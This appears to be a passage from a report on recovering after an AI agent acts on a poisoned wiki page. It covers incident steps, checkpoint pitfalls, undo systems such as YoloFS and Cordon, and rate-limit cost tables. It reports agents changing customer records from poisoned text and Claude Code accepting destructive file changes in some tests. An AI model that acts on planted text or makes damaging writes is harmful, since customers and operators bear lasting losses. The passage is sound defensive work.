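5. **Reverse or correct them.** Writes with an approaching undo deadline come first. For irreversible writes, staff limit the consequences, for example by warning customers or replacing a disclosed password.
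6. **Check what other agents have read since.** Staff run the same query on the other agents' logs and repeat the procedure for any that acted on the text. If step 4 already shows another agent spreading it, they should stop that agent immediately.

The agent should restart in a new session. Many agent programs can return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state, but this restores only the program's own state. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers money and then crashes. The software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. The paper includes reports of repeated or wrongly undone actions across 12 agent frameworks.

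Step 5 also needs a separate account, because step 2 disables the agent's. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a correcting action is a separate operation that needs permission and can fail. Staff should log these corrections too and confirm that each one worked.

### Undo systems

Waghmare and Sufi compared ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file without losing a colleague's later edits. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the colleague's work in the four trials where the two had changed different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so a person could resolve the conflict.

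The same idea works for databases. A conditional update could set a customer's plan back to Standard only if it is still Saver. If an employee has since moved the customer to another plan, the update does nothing. In Waghmare and Sufi's small tests, such updates restored the old value if nobody had changed the row since, and left any later changes intact. They didn't test two people writing at the same moment.

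Another approach keeps changes provisional until someone accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area and shows the agent what each command did. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command also deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight of them. It accepted the damage in the other three, but the user could still reject the changes before they became permanent. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one of the 11 tasks.

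YoloFS also asked for approval less often, averaging 0.4 requests per task across 112 routine tasks, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code. It completed 99% of the tasks, compared with 98% for Claude Code. Such a system could prevent many permanent losses, since 40% of the misuse reports with a known outcome described harm that nobody could fully repair. But it covers only files on one computer. It also can't undo a leak, so it still asks for approval before the agent opens sensitive files.

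*Cordon* (2026) applies transactions, a database technique that groups several steps so that they take effect together or not at all. In 15 trials with prepared failures, undoing the file changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. Cordon also cut token use by 24% to 28%, mostly by stopping unsafe runs early. Reversing local changes therefore takes little time compared with finding which ones to reverse and dealing with emails and payments that have already left the company.

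### Eight hours of writes

If someone discovers a poisoned wiki page eight hours after it appeared, and the account agent has changed 30 records an hour, up to 240 records need checking. Faster detection reduces that number proportionally, as does limiting how many records the agent may change per hour.

| Time until discovery | No limit | Limit of 10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 240 records | 80 records |
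| 2 hours | 60 records | 20 records |
| 30 minutes | 15 records | 5 records |

At the company's estimate of $4 per damaged record, the largest loss falls from $960 in the top left of the table to $20 in the bottom right. But a limit of 10 changes an hour would leave 160 changes waiting at the end of each day, most of them legitimate. A limit of 40 wouldn't delay normal work. It wouldn't reduce the 240 damaged records behind the $960 loss, but if an attacker filed thousands of tickets in one day, the agent could change at most 320 records in eight hours.

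Logging what the agent reads reduces the number of records staff have to check without slowing the agent. The outdated Saver page appears in only about 10 runs a day, so the query would return roughly 10 records, eight of them wrong, instead of 240. If nobody noticed the page for 30 working days, staff without the log would have 7,200 changes to check, which would take 240 hours at two minutes each. With the log, they would check about 300 changes in 10 hours and find the 240 damaged records among them.

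A narrower limit could expose the error on the first day. Few customers have a reason to move to a plan the company no longer sells, so the company could pause the agent after three such moves in a day and alert an employee. The Saver page would then damage three records before someone looked into it.
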